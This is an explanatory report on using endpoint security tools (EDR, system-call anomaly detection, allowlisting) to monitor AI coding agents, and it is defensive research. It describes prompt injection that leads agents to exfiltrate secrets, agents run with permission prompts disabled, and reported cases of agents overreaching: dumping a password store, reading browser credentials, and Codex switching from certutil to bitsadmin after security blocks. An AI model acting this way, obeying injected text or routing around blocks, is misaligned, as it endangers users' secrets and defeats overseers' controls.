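# Endpoint security as a model for monitoring AI agents

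## How endpoint security works and what agents do on a computer

Endpoint security protects the computers that people work on, such as laptops and desktops, with software that runs on the machines themselves. Security staff call them endpoints because they sit at the outer ends of a company's network. Three methods are relevant here. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) records activity on each machine, raises an alarm when some of it looks like an attack, and can block or undo that activity. Host intrusion detection, which is older and narrower, looks for attacks in the events inside one computer. Application allowlisting lets only approved programs run.

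AI agents now run on the same machines. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as running a command or editing a file. The most familiar are coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor. Fishbein (2026) reviewed about 16.9 million security alerts from many companies in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* and found that about 73,000, or under half a percent, concerned AI tools. But the monthly number of these alerts grew by 685% between February and June 2026.

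Can the tools that watch computers for intruders also watch agents, and should they be run by agent developers, operating system makers or independent security companies? Even the people who sell these tools disagree about what the existing ones can do. Chris Corde, chief product officer of the security company SentinelOne, said in an interview that conventional endpoint detection and response (EDR) cannot see into agent platforms (Alspach, 2026, *SentinelOne's Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is 'Flying Blind'*). Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), threat researchers at the security company Sysdig, say in *AI coding agents are running on your machines* that many existing detection rules apply to agents unchanged. They can both be right, because EDR records the files an agent opens and the programs it starts, but not the request that led to those actions.

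### What a computer can record about its programs

A running program is called a process, and processes can start other processes. When someone opens a spreadsheet attached to an email, the email program starts the spreadsheet program. If a macro in the spreadsheet starts a command shell (a program that runs typed commands), the shell becomes a child of the spreadsheet program. The process tree records which process started which. Investigators tend to read it early because it helps them spot odd launches, such as a shell started by a spreadsheet program rather than by a programmer's terminal window.

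Ordinary programs run in user mode, where each has private memory and none can access the hardware directly. The operating system's core, the kernel, runs in kernel mode and has access to everything. As TechTarget explains, a program in user mode must use a system call to request any privileged operation from the operating system. Opening a file, starting another process and contacting another computer all require system calls.

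This makes the kernel a good place to watch from. Almost everything a program does outside its own memory passes through a system call, and an ordinary program can't easily tamper with a recorder in the kernel. The drawback is that pieces of kernel code aren't isolated from each other. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* warns that when a kernel-mode driver crashes, the whole operating system crashes with it. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows machines around the world this way in 2024. Linux can reduce this risk with eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel after the kernel has checked that they are safe.

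### Endpoint detection and response

*An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats* (2021) notes that Anton Chuvakin, of the research firm Gartner, coined the name for endpoint detection and response (EDR) in 2013. In its plan to put EDR on federal computers, the White House (2021) defined it as continuous monitoring and collection of endpoint data together with rules-based automated response and analysis. Most detection still relies on rules that people wrote.

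*Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta et al., 2024) describes how Broadcom's commercial product Carbon Black works. A sensor, which is the security company's software on each machine, produces a continuous stream of events, such as a process starting or a file changing. This stream, called telemetry, goes to the company's servers, where a rule engine compares it with behavioural rules. These rules fire on what a program does, regardless of which program it is. One of the paper's example rules fires when any process changes a script that a Linux or Mac computer runs at startup, because an attacker who plants a command there gets back in after every restart. The rule fires regardless of how the attacker got permission to change the file.

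When a rule fires, the system creates an alert and adds information about the process, such as its reputation. It filters out some alerts that have proved harmless in the past. Analysts in the customer's security operations centre review the rest and search the stored telemetry to work out what happened. The service can also respond automatically by sending the sensor a command to kill a process known to be malicious. In the spreadsheet example, a rule against office programs starting shells would fire. An analyst would follow the process tree back to the email, stop the shell and look for the same email in other people's inboxes.

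Oliver and colleagues count about 1,500 events for every alert, and one customer with many tens of thousands of endpoints received between 38 million and 82 million alerts a day for a week. Most alerts are false, and analysts spend more than half their time on false ones. A single organisation's endpoints can produce trillions of events a day, and in 2024 Oliver and colleagues thought running a machine-learning model on all of them would be prohibitively expensive. They instead applied a statistical method to the alerts alone, grouping them by the command line that started the process. Just 1,638 groups accounted for over half of the 102 million alerts in their training data, because the same few harmless commands kept setting off the same rules. Using this repetition, the system filtered out 82% of false alerts and misjudged at most 0.1% of malicious ones.

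Many of the rules take their vocabulary from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE (2026) describes it as based on real-world observations. Its two main levels are techniques and tactics. A technique is something an attacker does, such as changing a startup script. A tactic is the goal that the technique serves, such as getting into a network, keeping a foothold there (persistence), stealing passwords (credential access), moving to other machines or carrying data out (exfiltration). The October release in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company systems, some of the newest concerned with AI. MITRE revises the catalogue as attackers change their methods. For example, the April release in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) split the old tactic of evading defences into two, one for hiding among normal activity and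 one for breaking security tools.

A rule can detect only the technique, and whoever writes the rule has to assume the tactic. When a sensor reports that a process has read a file of passwords, the label "credential access" is a guess about purpose. The guess is good only as long as attackers act differently from ordinary software, an assumption on which EDR as a whole depends.

Human attackers had made endpoint security less effective well before AI agents came along. In "living off the land" (LOTL), attackers mostly use tools already installed on the computer, such as the scripting shell PowerShell or the utilities that administrators use to manage other machines. CISA's *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the NSA, the FBI and several allied agencies, explains that this works because the tools are genuine, with valid signatures,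 and administrators run them every day. Companies that make endpoint detection and response (EDR) software may assume the tools are safe, and administrators who worry that EDR will block their work ask for exceptions. CISA's own test attackers often find overly broad exceptions for PsExec, a utility that runs commands on remote machines. Rules that look for exact text can also miss attacks, since attackers can write the same command in different ways. For example, one command for copying a Windows password database works equally well when the attacker shortens "activate instance ntds" to "ac i ntds".

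CISA's main advice is to establish what normal activity looks like for each network, user and application, and to look for departures from it. Agents complicate this because they are legitimate software that does things attackers do. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes some of their activity as indistinguishable from an intruder's to a behavioural engine.

### Host intrusion detection

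The idea of looking for departures from normal comes from host intrusion detection, which is decades older than EDR. The current guide from NIST, the US standards agency, is the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007). NIST published a draft revision in 2012 but retired it without finishing it.

Endpoint security software can detect attacks in two ways. The first is to match known bad patterns. For example, software can spot a hundred wrong passwords for one account within a minute, followed by a right one, using only the login records. The second is to learn what normal behaviour looks like and flag departures from it. Suppose a payroll program has spent two years opening its own database and sending pages to a printer, and one night it reads the web browser's saved passwords. That may not match any known pattern, but it is clearly unusual for that program. This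 second method can catch new attacks that pattern matching misses because nobody has catalogued them yet, but it also raises false alarms when legitimate work changes.

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tries several present-day versions of these methods on agents, and they give a fair idea of the range:

- AIDE compares files before and after a period and reports which ones changed.
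- Falco applies rules written in advance to events as they happen.
- STIDE learns which runs of six consecutive system calls occur during normal work, and flags any run it hasn't met before.
- UNICORN models a graph of how processes, files and connections have affected one another.

The paper also warns that test results for these detectors can mislead. Agents routinely update their own stored state, so a detector that flags every change to those files will seem to catch attacks very well, even though it can't distinguish an attack from an ordinary save.

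Modern EDR products now do much of this, and the two methods are not clearly distinct. EDR mainly adds central collection across many machines and the means to respond.

Learning what is normal for a program works because its code limits what it does. A payroll program may have thousands of functions, but they are all in the code, and none of them reads browser passwords. Hernández and Lo Prete call this the premise of conventional monitoring and argue that agents don't fit it. An agent's code stays the same from day to day, but what the agent does depends on the prompt, which changes every time.

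### Application allowlisting

Antivirus software blocks what is known to be bad and permits the rest. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) describes the opposite method, now called allowlisting, which permits known good activity and blocks everything else. Its simplest example is a public kiosk where visitors can run only a web browser. If a visitor plugs in a memory stick with a game or a virus on it, the computer will not run either one, even if nobody has seen that virus before.

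The software can recognise an approved program in three common ways. Approval by path allows anything inside a certain folder. It takes little upkeep, but an attacker who can put a file into the folder can run it, so the folder needs strict controls on who may write to it. Approval by file hash uses a number computed from the file's exact contents. The hash stays the same if the file is moved or renamed, but every update changes it, and the updated program won't run until the new hash is on the list. Approval by publisher relies on the digital signature that a software company attaches to its programs. The list needs changing only when there is a new publisher or an existing one changes its key, but this method allows everything the publisher has signed, including old versions with known security holes. Sedgewick and colleagues think that combining signatures and hashes generally gives the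 best protection, if the organisation can keep up with the maintenance.

They also advise starting in audit mode, in which the software logs what it would have blocked but doesn't block it. The method suits centrally managed computers that do the same work every day. A programmer's laptop is close to the worst case because new tools are installed every week, and coding agents mostly run on programmers' laptops.

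All this relies on the idea that identifying a program tells you whether to trust it. That is roughly true of a browser on a kiosk, but it was never quite true of PowerShell or a programming language's interpreter, because these run whatever script they receive. Some allowlisting products can approve individual scripts, while others can only permit or block a whole scripting language. An agent is like an interpreter in this respect. Its valid signature from a well-known company shows who made it, but not what it will do.

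### What an agent does on a computer

Suppose a programmer types a request to fix a failing test. The agent program sends the request to an AI model, which usually runs on its developer's servers, not on the programmer's laptop. The model returns a tool call, a request to use one of the agent's tools, such as a command shell, a file editor or a web page fetcher. The first tool call might be to run the tests. The agent program starts a shell, the shell runs that one command and exits, and the agent program sends the output back to the model. Based on the error message, the model returns another call, perhaps to open the file where the error occurred. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final reply. Hernández and Lo Prete observed a session in which the cycle ran five times in ten seconds while the programmer saw a single response.

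An agent does all of this with the user's permissions, so it can typically read any file, start any program and connect to any address that the user can, unless its own safety settings or an outside limit prevents it. Hernández and Lo Prete conclude that agents are more like people at a keyboard than like conventional programs. An agent can also be just a short script that calls a model, rather than a named product. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) sets out to find agents of this kind.

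Because the agent acts under the user's identity, its actions appear in the logs as the user's. Fishbein explains that suspicious activity the user knew nothing about used to be strong evidence that an attacker had taken over the machine, but now the analyst must first establish whether an agent did it. The triage method of Oliver and colleagues may also work less well with agents, because it depends on harmless commands repeating almost word for word, and a model composes new ones for each task. This is a guess, because they did not test the method on agents in their 2024 work.

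A sensor can record every step of the cycle that touches the operating system, but not the prompt or the model's reasons. *ADR* (2026), which describes a detection system for agents in companies, argues that existing EDR tools collect data on files, processes and network traffic but lack the context needed to understand why an action occurred. Researchers call this distance between system events and their purpose the semantic gap. The gap existed before agents, but an ordinary program's purpose changes little from day to day, so an analyst can learn it once.

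### Three kinds of trouble

People who talk about monitoring AI agents often have different dangers in mind, and the evidence that would reveal one may be useless for detecting another.

The danger that gets the most attention is hijacking by prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In Microsoft's example, a user asks a coding agent about a project, and the agent looks up the answer in the project's online documentation. Someone has hidden a command in that page telling any agent that reads it to open a local file of settings and secrets and send the contents to an outside address. The attacker needs no password or software flaw, because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, through the same channel, and can't reliably tell them apart. Malicious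 instructions can also come from project files. Google Cloud points out that coding agents take standing instructions from files in the project folder, which can influence what the agent ignores, which files it trusts and what it does automatically.

The injection takes place inside the model's computation, where no system call reveals it. A sensor can detect only the actions that follow, when the agent opens the secrets file and connects to an address it has never used. A monitor that reads the agent's inputs could detect the hidden text before the agent acts on it.

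An agent can also overstep or make a mistake when no attacker is involved. Fishbein reports an agent that needed a single access token on a Mac and, to get it, wrote every secret in the system's password store to a temporary file. In another case, Cursor started PowerShell, which used a Windows utility to copy the memory of a running process, a well-known way of stealing passwords. Fishbein thinks Cursor was probably trying to debug something. Neither case involved malicious instructions, so a scanner for them would find nothing. An EDR rule for stolen credentials would fire, and the analyst would then have to explain what looked like password theft but involved no attacker. Such episodes are more likely when users start agents with the option that stops them asking for permission, which Fishbein regards as the main risk in the data.

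In Fishbein's figures, 94.1% of the AI-related alerts were false alarms, 5.8% were real exposures such as the ones above, and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, were real attacks. Those attacks were mostly fraudulent emails that used the names of AI companies, and no confirmed attack came from a company's own agent. This is only partly reassuring, because a hijacked agent that triggered no alert rule would not be counted.

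The remaining danger is a person who misuses an agent on purpose. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) describes a single operator who broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The recovered records show 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands that the AI executed, about five per prompt. MITRE added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to its catalogue in October 2026. In such a case the agent's actions match the user's request, so a monitor can't detect the misuse by comparing the two and would have to judge the request itself.

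It would also have to be in the right place. The Mexican operator's records came from servers that the attacker controlled, where no victim's security team had a sensor. A sensor at one of the agencies could at best have recorded the commands as they arrived, much as it would any other intruder's. The model's developer is better placed to detect this activity. Anthropic says it disrupted an espionage campaign in November 2025 in which the attackers used an AI agent to orchestrate the work. According to Check Point Research, independent researchers disputed that account because Anthropic published no technical traces that others could check, and only Anthropic's monitoring of its own service had detected the activity.

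## Learning normal behaviour from system calls

A detector that looks for departures from normal behaviour first needs a description of normal behaviour. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) sets out a general way to build one. The model keeps statistical profiles of users and programs, with measurements such as how often a person logs in or how much processor time a program uses, and reports any measurement too far from its past average.

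Most later systems profiled people, but Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, tried profiling programs. They chose programs that run with full administrator rights, partly because these can do the most damage and partly because they are predictable. A mail server does one job in much the same way every day, while its users change their habits.

### The 1996 experiment

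Forrest and colleagues recorded the system calls of two programs on Sun workstations: sendmail, which delivers email, and lpr, which sends documents to a printer. To learn what was normal for sendmail, they sent 112 artificial messages of varying length and content, including some that sendmail had to forward or bounce. This produced more than 1.5 million system calls. They kept the order of the calls and threw away the details, such as which file the program opened. For each call, they listed which calls had followed it one place later, two places later and so on, within a short window.

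The list for sendmail was small. It had about 1,500 entries with windows of six calls, and hardly any new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Other programs were clearly different, with between about 5% and 32% of their call pairs missing from sendmail's list.

The researchers then ran four known attacks. One made sendmail add text to a protected file, and 4.1% of the pairs in that trace were new. Another overflowed sendmail's memory with an oversized log message, and between 1.5% and 4.2% were new. An attack on lpr produced 1.4% new pairs, and one that abused an old sendmail feature for unpacking encoded files produced 0.3%.

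When two accounts forwarded their mail to each other in an endless loop, 1.8% of the pairs were new, a higher figure than for either of those last two attacks, even though no attacker was involved. So the method measures how unusual a run is, not how dangerous it is. The experiment also gave no false-alarm rate for daily use, because the researchers had built the list to cover all their harmless messages.

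### Counting unseen windows

Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, changed the way they recorded the calls and measured false alarms on machines in daily use. Their version stores every distinct run of consecutive calls of a fixed length. They used a length of ten, but three is enough to show how it works. Suppose a program produces this trace during training:

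open, read, read, write, close

A window three calls long slides along the trace one call at a time and gives three entries for the list:

- open, read, read
- read, read, write
- read, write, close

Later the program produces a new trace: open, read, write, close. Of its two windows, "read, write, close" is on the list but "open, read, write" isn't, so half the windows are new. The cause may be harmless, such as copying a shorter file that took one read rather than two. In that case, training on files of different lengths would have prevented the alarm.

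Hofmeyr and colleagues also measured how much each new window differed from the closest one on the list. In the example, "open, read, write" differs from "open, read, read" in one call out of three. A detector with a threshold can ignore differences that small.

They traced lpr for two weeks on 77 machines at MIT, which printed 2,766 jobs. After training on 700 jobs, the detector raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day, at a threshold that still caught the one lpr attack they had. Doubling the training data halved the false alarm rate. Some alarms pointed to real faults, such as a job so large that lpr ran out of disk space. But a profile from one site didn't fit another. The University of New Mexico ran the same program on the same operating system, and fewer than half of the system-call sequences on either site's list appeared on the other's.

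Forrest and colleagues stated two assumptions behind their method, and both are problematic for agents. The first is that a program makes system calls in a consistent order, because its code doesn't change. The second is that an attack makes the program do something unusual, by triggering a rare error, replacing the program's code or starting a new process.

### The same agent on two tasks

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to correct a spelling mistake in a help file. In simplified form, the agent program's system calls might be open, read, write, close. The programmer then asks it to run the project's tests. The agent program creates a channel for the output, starts a shell, reads the output and waits for the shell to finish, so its calls are pipe, fork, read, wait. The two tasks have no window of three consecutive calls in common. A detector trained only on the first task would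 flag every such window of the second, even though both requests were harmless and the agent program was the same.

Training on both tasks would fix this case. An agent program has a limited set of tools, so its own calls may well settle into a pattern after enough training. Most of the variety comes from the programs it starts. One task runs a compiler, another searches old versions of the code, and another runs a script that the model has just written and nobody will run again. A list trained before the script was written can't have covered it.

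Missed attacks are a more serious problem than these false alarms. Because the method ignores which file a program opens, reading a help file and reading a private key can produce identical windows. The attacks on sendmail and lpr exploited faults in those programs and so disturbed the order of their calls. A hijacked agent doesn't need a fault to exploit, because it already has the user's permissions and can read the key with the same tool it uses for its other work. Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss an intruder who used another person's account, and a hijacked agent is much like such an intruder. Every method of this kind is also weak against attackers who imitate normal behaviour.

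### Three coding agents in the process table

Hernández and Lo Prete recorded the system calls of the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Before they could write rules about agents, they had to work out which processes were agents, which isn't obvious from the process table. Claude Code runs on Bun, a runtime for JavaScript programs, from a location that depends on how the user installed it. Gemini CLI is a script, so it appears in the table as Node.js, an interpreter that many unrelated programs also use. Codex CLI is a standalone program with its own path. No single test identifies all three, so the researchers mapped each agent's installation paths and parent processes separately.

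The kernel recorded 64 program launches in the ten-second session they captured, about 13 for each of the agent's five cycles. It also recorded several encrypted connections and a process tree several levels deep. Forrest and colleagues had thought it highly likely that a successful intruder would need to start a new process, which a detector should notice. One extra process is much harder to notice when an agent starts 64 in ten seconds.

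Hernández and Lo Prete argue that agents are more like people at a keyboard than like conventional programs. If they are right, a baseline of normal behaviour will be harder to build for agents than for programs. Researchers in the 1990s turned to programs partly because users were so hard to predict.

Unlike most people, an agent works in a fixed cycle of calling a model and running a command. This cycle may help a sensor recognise that an agent is running, but it is less useful for spotting a hijacked one, since it looks the same whether the agent is fixing a test or copying keys.

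### Profiling the user or the agent

Going back to profiling users looks unpromising. An agent normally works under its user's account, so a single profile would have to cover both a person and a program that works many times faster. After a few weeks of training, the profile would include most of what the agent can do as normal behaviour. Forrest and colleagues noted that if every possible sequence counts as normal, the detector can never find an anomaly. Giving the agent a separate account would keep the two records apart, but the agent's own record would be just as varied.

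Using a profile for each agent again depends on recognising the agents. Sysdig's approach works for products that someone has mapped in advance. *Detecting Shadow AI* tested whether behaviour alone could reveal unmapped ones. On a Windows workstation, the researchers ran 12 small agents they had written for the test and nine harmless workloads, five times each. Three of the harmless workloads were "behavioural twins", scripts that did exactly what one of the agents did but connected to an ordinary service, such as a library of Python packages, instead of an AI model.

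One rule flagged any interpreter that had an encrypted connection to the outside and had started a shell. It flagged nine of the 12 agents, but also four of the nine harmless workloads, namely all three twins and npm install, a command that programmers routinely run to download packages. A broader rule that applied to any program flagged ten agents and four harmless workloads. On the researchers' workstation, it also flagged the code editor and the Windows desktop.

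The researchers' own detector also checks which remote service a program connects to. It flags a program that has started a shell and is connected to a known AI service, and it uses other clues, such as a model running on the machine itself. It found all 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the harmless workloads. These results somewhat overstate its accuracy, because the researchers had corrected the detector using some of the same test cases and scanned within seconds of each agent starting.

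The scan could not detect an agent inside WSL 2, the Linux system that runs within Windows, or one that reached its model through an unlisted relay. It also missed an agent that ran for five seconds and exited before the scan. When an agent connected only now and then, 15 of 40 randomly timed scans found it. Some AI services share their network addresses with unrelated websites, and Windows kept the name associated with a connection for five minutes at most, so an hourly scan would usually miss an agent that kept a connection to one of these services open. Continuous recording would catch the short-lived agents, but a sensor would still have to identify the service at the other end of each connection.

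Even perfect recognition would only determine which profile to apply. A profile of Claude Code as a whole has to cover everything people ask it to do.

### Profiling the task

Profiling by task is more promising in principle, since an agent uses a computer differently when fixing a bug than when answering a research question. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* comes closest to testing this directly. The researchers gave a cut-down version of OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own machine, four kinds of work: coding, research questions, system operations and general assistance. They trained the detectors on 176 harmless runs and held back 60 others to count false alarms. They also used 55 malicious runs, in which an attack changed the agent's own memory, instructions or settings. In 35 of these, the model had followed planted instructions, and in the other 20 the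 researchers made the change directly from the agent's account.

STIDE, which looks for unseen sequences of six system calls, had a separate profile for each kind of work. It caught all 55 attacks but also flagged 58 of the 60 harmless runs, so it did little better than a detector that flags everything. It even flagged 26 of the 28 harmless runs in which the agent left its stored files alone.

Part of the trouble was that a single unseen window in any of the watched programs was enough to flag a whole run, even if the run had 20,000 windows. Each kind of work also had only 35 to 51 training runs, whereas Hofmeyr and colleagues trained on 700 print jobs for a much simpler program. More training and a more lenient threshold would presumably reduce the false alarms, at the risk of missing some attacks. The 58 out of 60 is a result for this set-up and probably not the best the method can do.

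A simpler detector in the same study is closer to what Denning proposed. It checks each write to the agent's stored files and flags the run if the size of the change, or the time since the last write, is at least two standard deviations from the average. It flagged ten of the 60 harmless runs with one profile for all work, and seven with a profile for each kind of work. The 60 runs were 20 scenarios repeated three times each, so a change in one scenario could account for this modest gain.

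| Method | Attacks caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen runs of six system calls (STIDE) | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| Any change to the agent's stored files (AIDE) | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Graph of processes and files (UNICORN) | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Fixed rule on changes to stored files (Falco) | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| Size and timing of writes, one profile | 19 of 23 | 10 of 60 |
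| Size and timing of writes, a profile per kind of work | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Decision tree on similar measurements | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

The totals differ because some methods couldn't judge every run. This matters most for the methods with the fewest false alarms, which need a write whose size they can measure. Only 23 of the 55 attacks had one. The rest included attacks that deleted a file or changed its permissions. The detector with a profile for each kind of work caught 20 of the 55 attacks, or just over a third.

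"Coding" is a very broad category, and a profile for a narrower task like "fix this failing test" might work better. But the detector would then need to know the current task from the prompt, which system calls don't reveal.

*TraceAegis* (2025) instead builds its profile from the order of an agent's tool calls and the input and output of each one. A gateway between the agent and its tools can collect this without access to the prompt or the model's reasoning. For an agent with a narrow job, this could well restore a usable baseline. An agent that handles refunds, for example, might always look up the order and check the policy before it issues a payment, so a payment without those steps would stand out. Coding agents are probably harder to profile this way because so much of their work goes through one tool, the command shell. A sequence such as "shell, edit, shell" fits almost any programming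 task, so the detector would have to analyse the commands themselves.

### Sysdig's four fixed rules

Hernández and Lo Prete consider profiling promising but unsolved, so for now they rely on four fixed rules. Each rule describes an event worth reporting whatever the agent normally does. The rules don't evaluate prompts or intentions, so one rule can catch any attack that ends with the agent reading a password file, whether it began with a poisoned web page or a malicious tool server.

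The installation rule fires when a package manager, download tool or installer script starts a process that matches the installation of a known agent. This gives the security team a list of machines with agents on them, and a company that bans agents can treat every alert as a violation. The rule can miss an agent that was on the machine before the sensor was installed, and it has no known installation pattern to match for a home-made agent. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, a short Python agent that needed no installation left only two traces on the computer, a network connection and a shell.

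Another rule protects the folders that hold agents' settings and the access tokens for the user's AI account. It raises an alert when any process other than the agent and the processes it starts reads or writes there. This should catch ordinary password-stealing malware, whatever tool the malware uses, but it won't catch the agent itself. Backslash Security documented an attack on Cursor in which a malicious tool server got the agent to run a shell command that sent out credentials from Cursor's own settings file. Sysdig's rules cover the three command-line agents and not Cursor, but the same attack on one of those agents would probably escape this rule, because the agent itself would have started the shell.

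The rule on sensitive files fires when one of the agent's own processes reads a file such as a store of credentials. Of the four rules, it is the most direct check on a hijacked agent. But it depends on a list of files, so it can miss a customer database in an ordinary project folder or a password that someone pasted into a notes file. It can't detect harm that involves no secrets, such as an agent deleting a week's work. It also fires when the user has asked the agent to use the credentials.

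The remaining rule fires if the command that starts an agent contains an option known to switch off permission prompts or other safety checks. The alert arrives before the agent has done anything, so there is still time to stop it. But the rule would miss a check that someone switches off later in a settings file, or a new option that hasn't been added to the rule yet. Hernández and Lo Prete say they are still studying how to detect agents that get around their own safety checks by less direct means.

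All four rules depend on Sysdig's map of each agent's files and processes, which someone has to update as the products change. Hernández and Lo Prete say they tuned the rules on production systems, but they give no error rates. The Falco rule in the table above is a different one, which the researchers wrote for their own test. It fired on changes to the agent's stored files and flagged about a third of the harmless runs, so a fixed rule can also raise many false alarms. Agents presumably read credential files less often than they change their stored files, so Sysdig's rule on sensitive files should raise fewer false alarms. But a coding agent needs credentials for some ordinary jobs, such as publishing a package or logging in to a cloud service.

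## Attack alarms set off by coding agents at Sophos customers

Sysdig wrote its four rules with agents in mind, but most of the behavioural rules already running on company computers are older and target malware and human intruders. In July 2026 the security company Sophos published a first look at how coding agents trigger these older rules. It covers only alarms traced to an agent on customers' Windows machines during seven days of June 2026.

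### What Sophos counted

Some of Sophos' rules block an action, while its silent rules only record it. Sophos sorted the alarms from each by ATT&CK tactic and counted the machines on which they occurred:

| Tactic | Blocking rules | Silent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access | 56.2% | under 10% |
| Execution | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion | under 5% | 38.5% |
| Command and control | under 5% | 34.0% |

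Execution means running an attacker's code, and command and control means exchanging messages with a machine the attacker has taken over. Sophos attributes the silent alarms to agents connecting to the network, starting other programs and writing commands that resemble an attacker's. Another 4.1% of the blocking alarms came from agents trying to run programs with a low reputation score. None of the programs Sophos examined seemed malicious.

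The difference between the two columns probably reflects Sophos' choices about what to block more than the agents' behavior. A security company has good reason to block a program that decrypts passwords, but blocking every unusual network connection would break a lot of ordinary software. So the 56.2% doesn't mean that most of what agents do involves credentials.

The shares also don't measure how common these alarms are. Sophos counted unique machines, so a machine where an agent set off a rule once counts the same as one where it did so 500 times. Sophos didn't say how many machines had agents on them or how many raised an alarm. The three largest percentages for blocking rules are consistent with a total as small as 73 machines, though the real total may be much larger.

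The shares also don't give a false-alarm rate, the proportion of harmless actions that set off an alarm. To calculate it, Sophos would have to count the harmless actions that didn't set off an alarm. Sophos calls the data a "first-pass, short signal dump".

The individual cases are more informative, because they show what each rule was for and what the agent was doing when it fired.

### Decrypting the browser's saved logins

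One rule accounted for 42.6% of the credential-access blocks. It fires when a process uses the Data Protection API, a Windows service, to decrypt login data saved in a web browser. Windows ties this encryption to the user's account, so a program running as that user can generally decrypt the data. Password-stealing malware exploits this, and the rule is meant to stop it.

GStack, a widely used pack of add-on skills for coding agents, does the same thing. One of its skills lets an agent operate a web browser. In Sophos' example, Claude Code used this skill, which started PowerShell through two other programs, and PowerShell decrypted the browser data. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but thinks the rule should fire anyway.

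An agent that browses the web reads pages written by strangers, so it is unusually exposed to prompt injection, and the decrypted data may give it access to the user's email or bank account. A programmer who wants an agent to use one website could set up a separate browser profile logged in only to that site.

In another case that looked worse, Claude Code shut down the browser's processes and ran a Python script that read the browser's saved credentials. It also ran a command to list the contents of Windows' own credential store. The user had started Claude Code with the option that skips permission prompts. Sophos says the listing command alone would be enough to get one of its analysts on a call.

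### Trying another download tool after a block

To install Python, OpenAI's Codex tried to download the installer with certutil, a Windows utility for managing security certificates that can also fetch files from the web. A Sophos rule blocked it. One second later Codex tried again, saving the file to a different place, and the same rule blocked that too. About ten minutes later it tried several more variations of the certutil command, which also failed, and within three seconds it had switched to bitsadmin, a Windows utility for background downloads. A different rule blocked that attempt.

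Attackers often download malware with these utilities, a form of "living off the land" that both rules target. Codex was downloading from python.org, Python's official site, and nobody had told it to use either utility.

A coding agent presumably treats a blocked download much like a broken link or a mistyped option, so it tries something else. Programmers want this persistence in a coding assistant. But Sophos points out that changing tools after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, and that harmless agents now do it routinely.

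It also makes a gap in the rules more serious. If Sophos had covered certutil but not bitsadmin, the download would have gone through. An agent with a command shell has many other ways to fetch a file, including a few lines of Python if the machine has it. So a rule against one tool may only lead the agent to use another that the sensor doesn't watch.

Attackers deliberately look for such gaps. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker who used about a dozen AI agents to write malware and test it against endpoint products from Sophos and CrowdStrike. The agents produced nearly 80 modules using more than 70 evasion techniques. The attacker later deployed ransomware.

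Sophos lists cycling through download tools among the behaviors that defenders have good reason to flag. The Hacker News is more lenient and suggests narrowing the download rules by the agent's process name, its working folder or the reputation of the download site. The site's reputation seems the best basis, because a hijacked Codex would have the same process name and folder but might well download from a different address. This isn't a complete safeguard, since attackers sometimes put malware on reputable sites. But a company could reasonably let agents download from python.org, log those downloads, and keep blocking the same command for unknown addresses.

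### Writing to the startup folder

Windows runs whatever is in a user's startup folder each time that user signs in, so attackers use the folder for persistence. Sophos' rule blocks writes to the folder unless they come from something like a trusted installer.

Cursor set it off by running a PowerShell script that tried to put another script in the folder. The file's name, Launch-EZConvert-ConsoleOnly, suggests that it was meant to start an application called EZConvert. Perhaps the programmer was building EZConvert and wanted it to open at sign-in. Sophos couldn't confirm this because it didn't have the script's contents.

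This rule should keep firing, and the decision is easier than it is for downloads. Coding agents seldom need to change what runs at startup, and a programmer who wants the change can copy the file in by hand. If the script is malicious, it will keep running long after the agent's session ends.

### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Whether a company can afford to keep a rule depends partly on how many of its alarms are real. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate largely determines this, because attacks are so rare compared with ordinary activity. The argument uses Bayes' rule. Applied to an agent's commands, it is:

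P(harmful | alarm) = P(alarm | harmful) × P(harmful) / [P(alarm | harmful) × P(harmful) + P(alarm | harmless) × P(harmless)]

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability that a command is harmful given that it set off an alarm. The top of the fraction is the share of all commands that are harmful and set off an alarm. The bottom is the share that set off an alarm for any reason.

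At a hypothetical company, agents run 400,000 commands a day, four of them harmful. A rule catches 99% of the harmful commands, or 3.96 a day on average. If it also fires on one in 100,000 harmless commands, it raises four false alarms a day, so about half of its alarms are real. At one in 10,000, it raises 40 false alarms a day, and only about 9% of its alarms are real. The table adds two more cases.

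| Harmful commands caught | Harmless commands flagged | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 4 | 50% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 4 | 41% |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 40 | 9% |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 400 | 1% |

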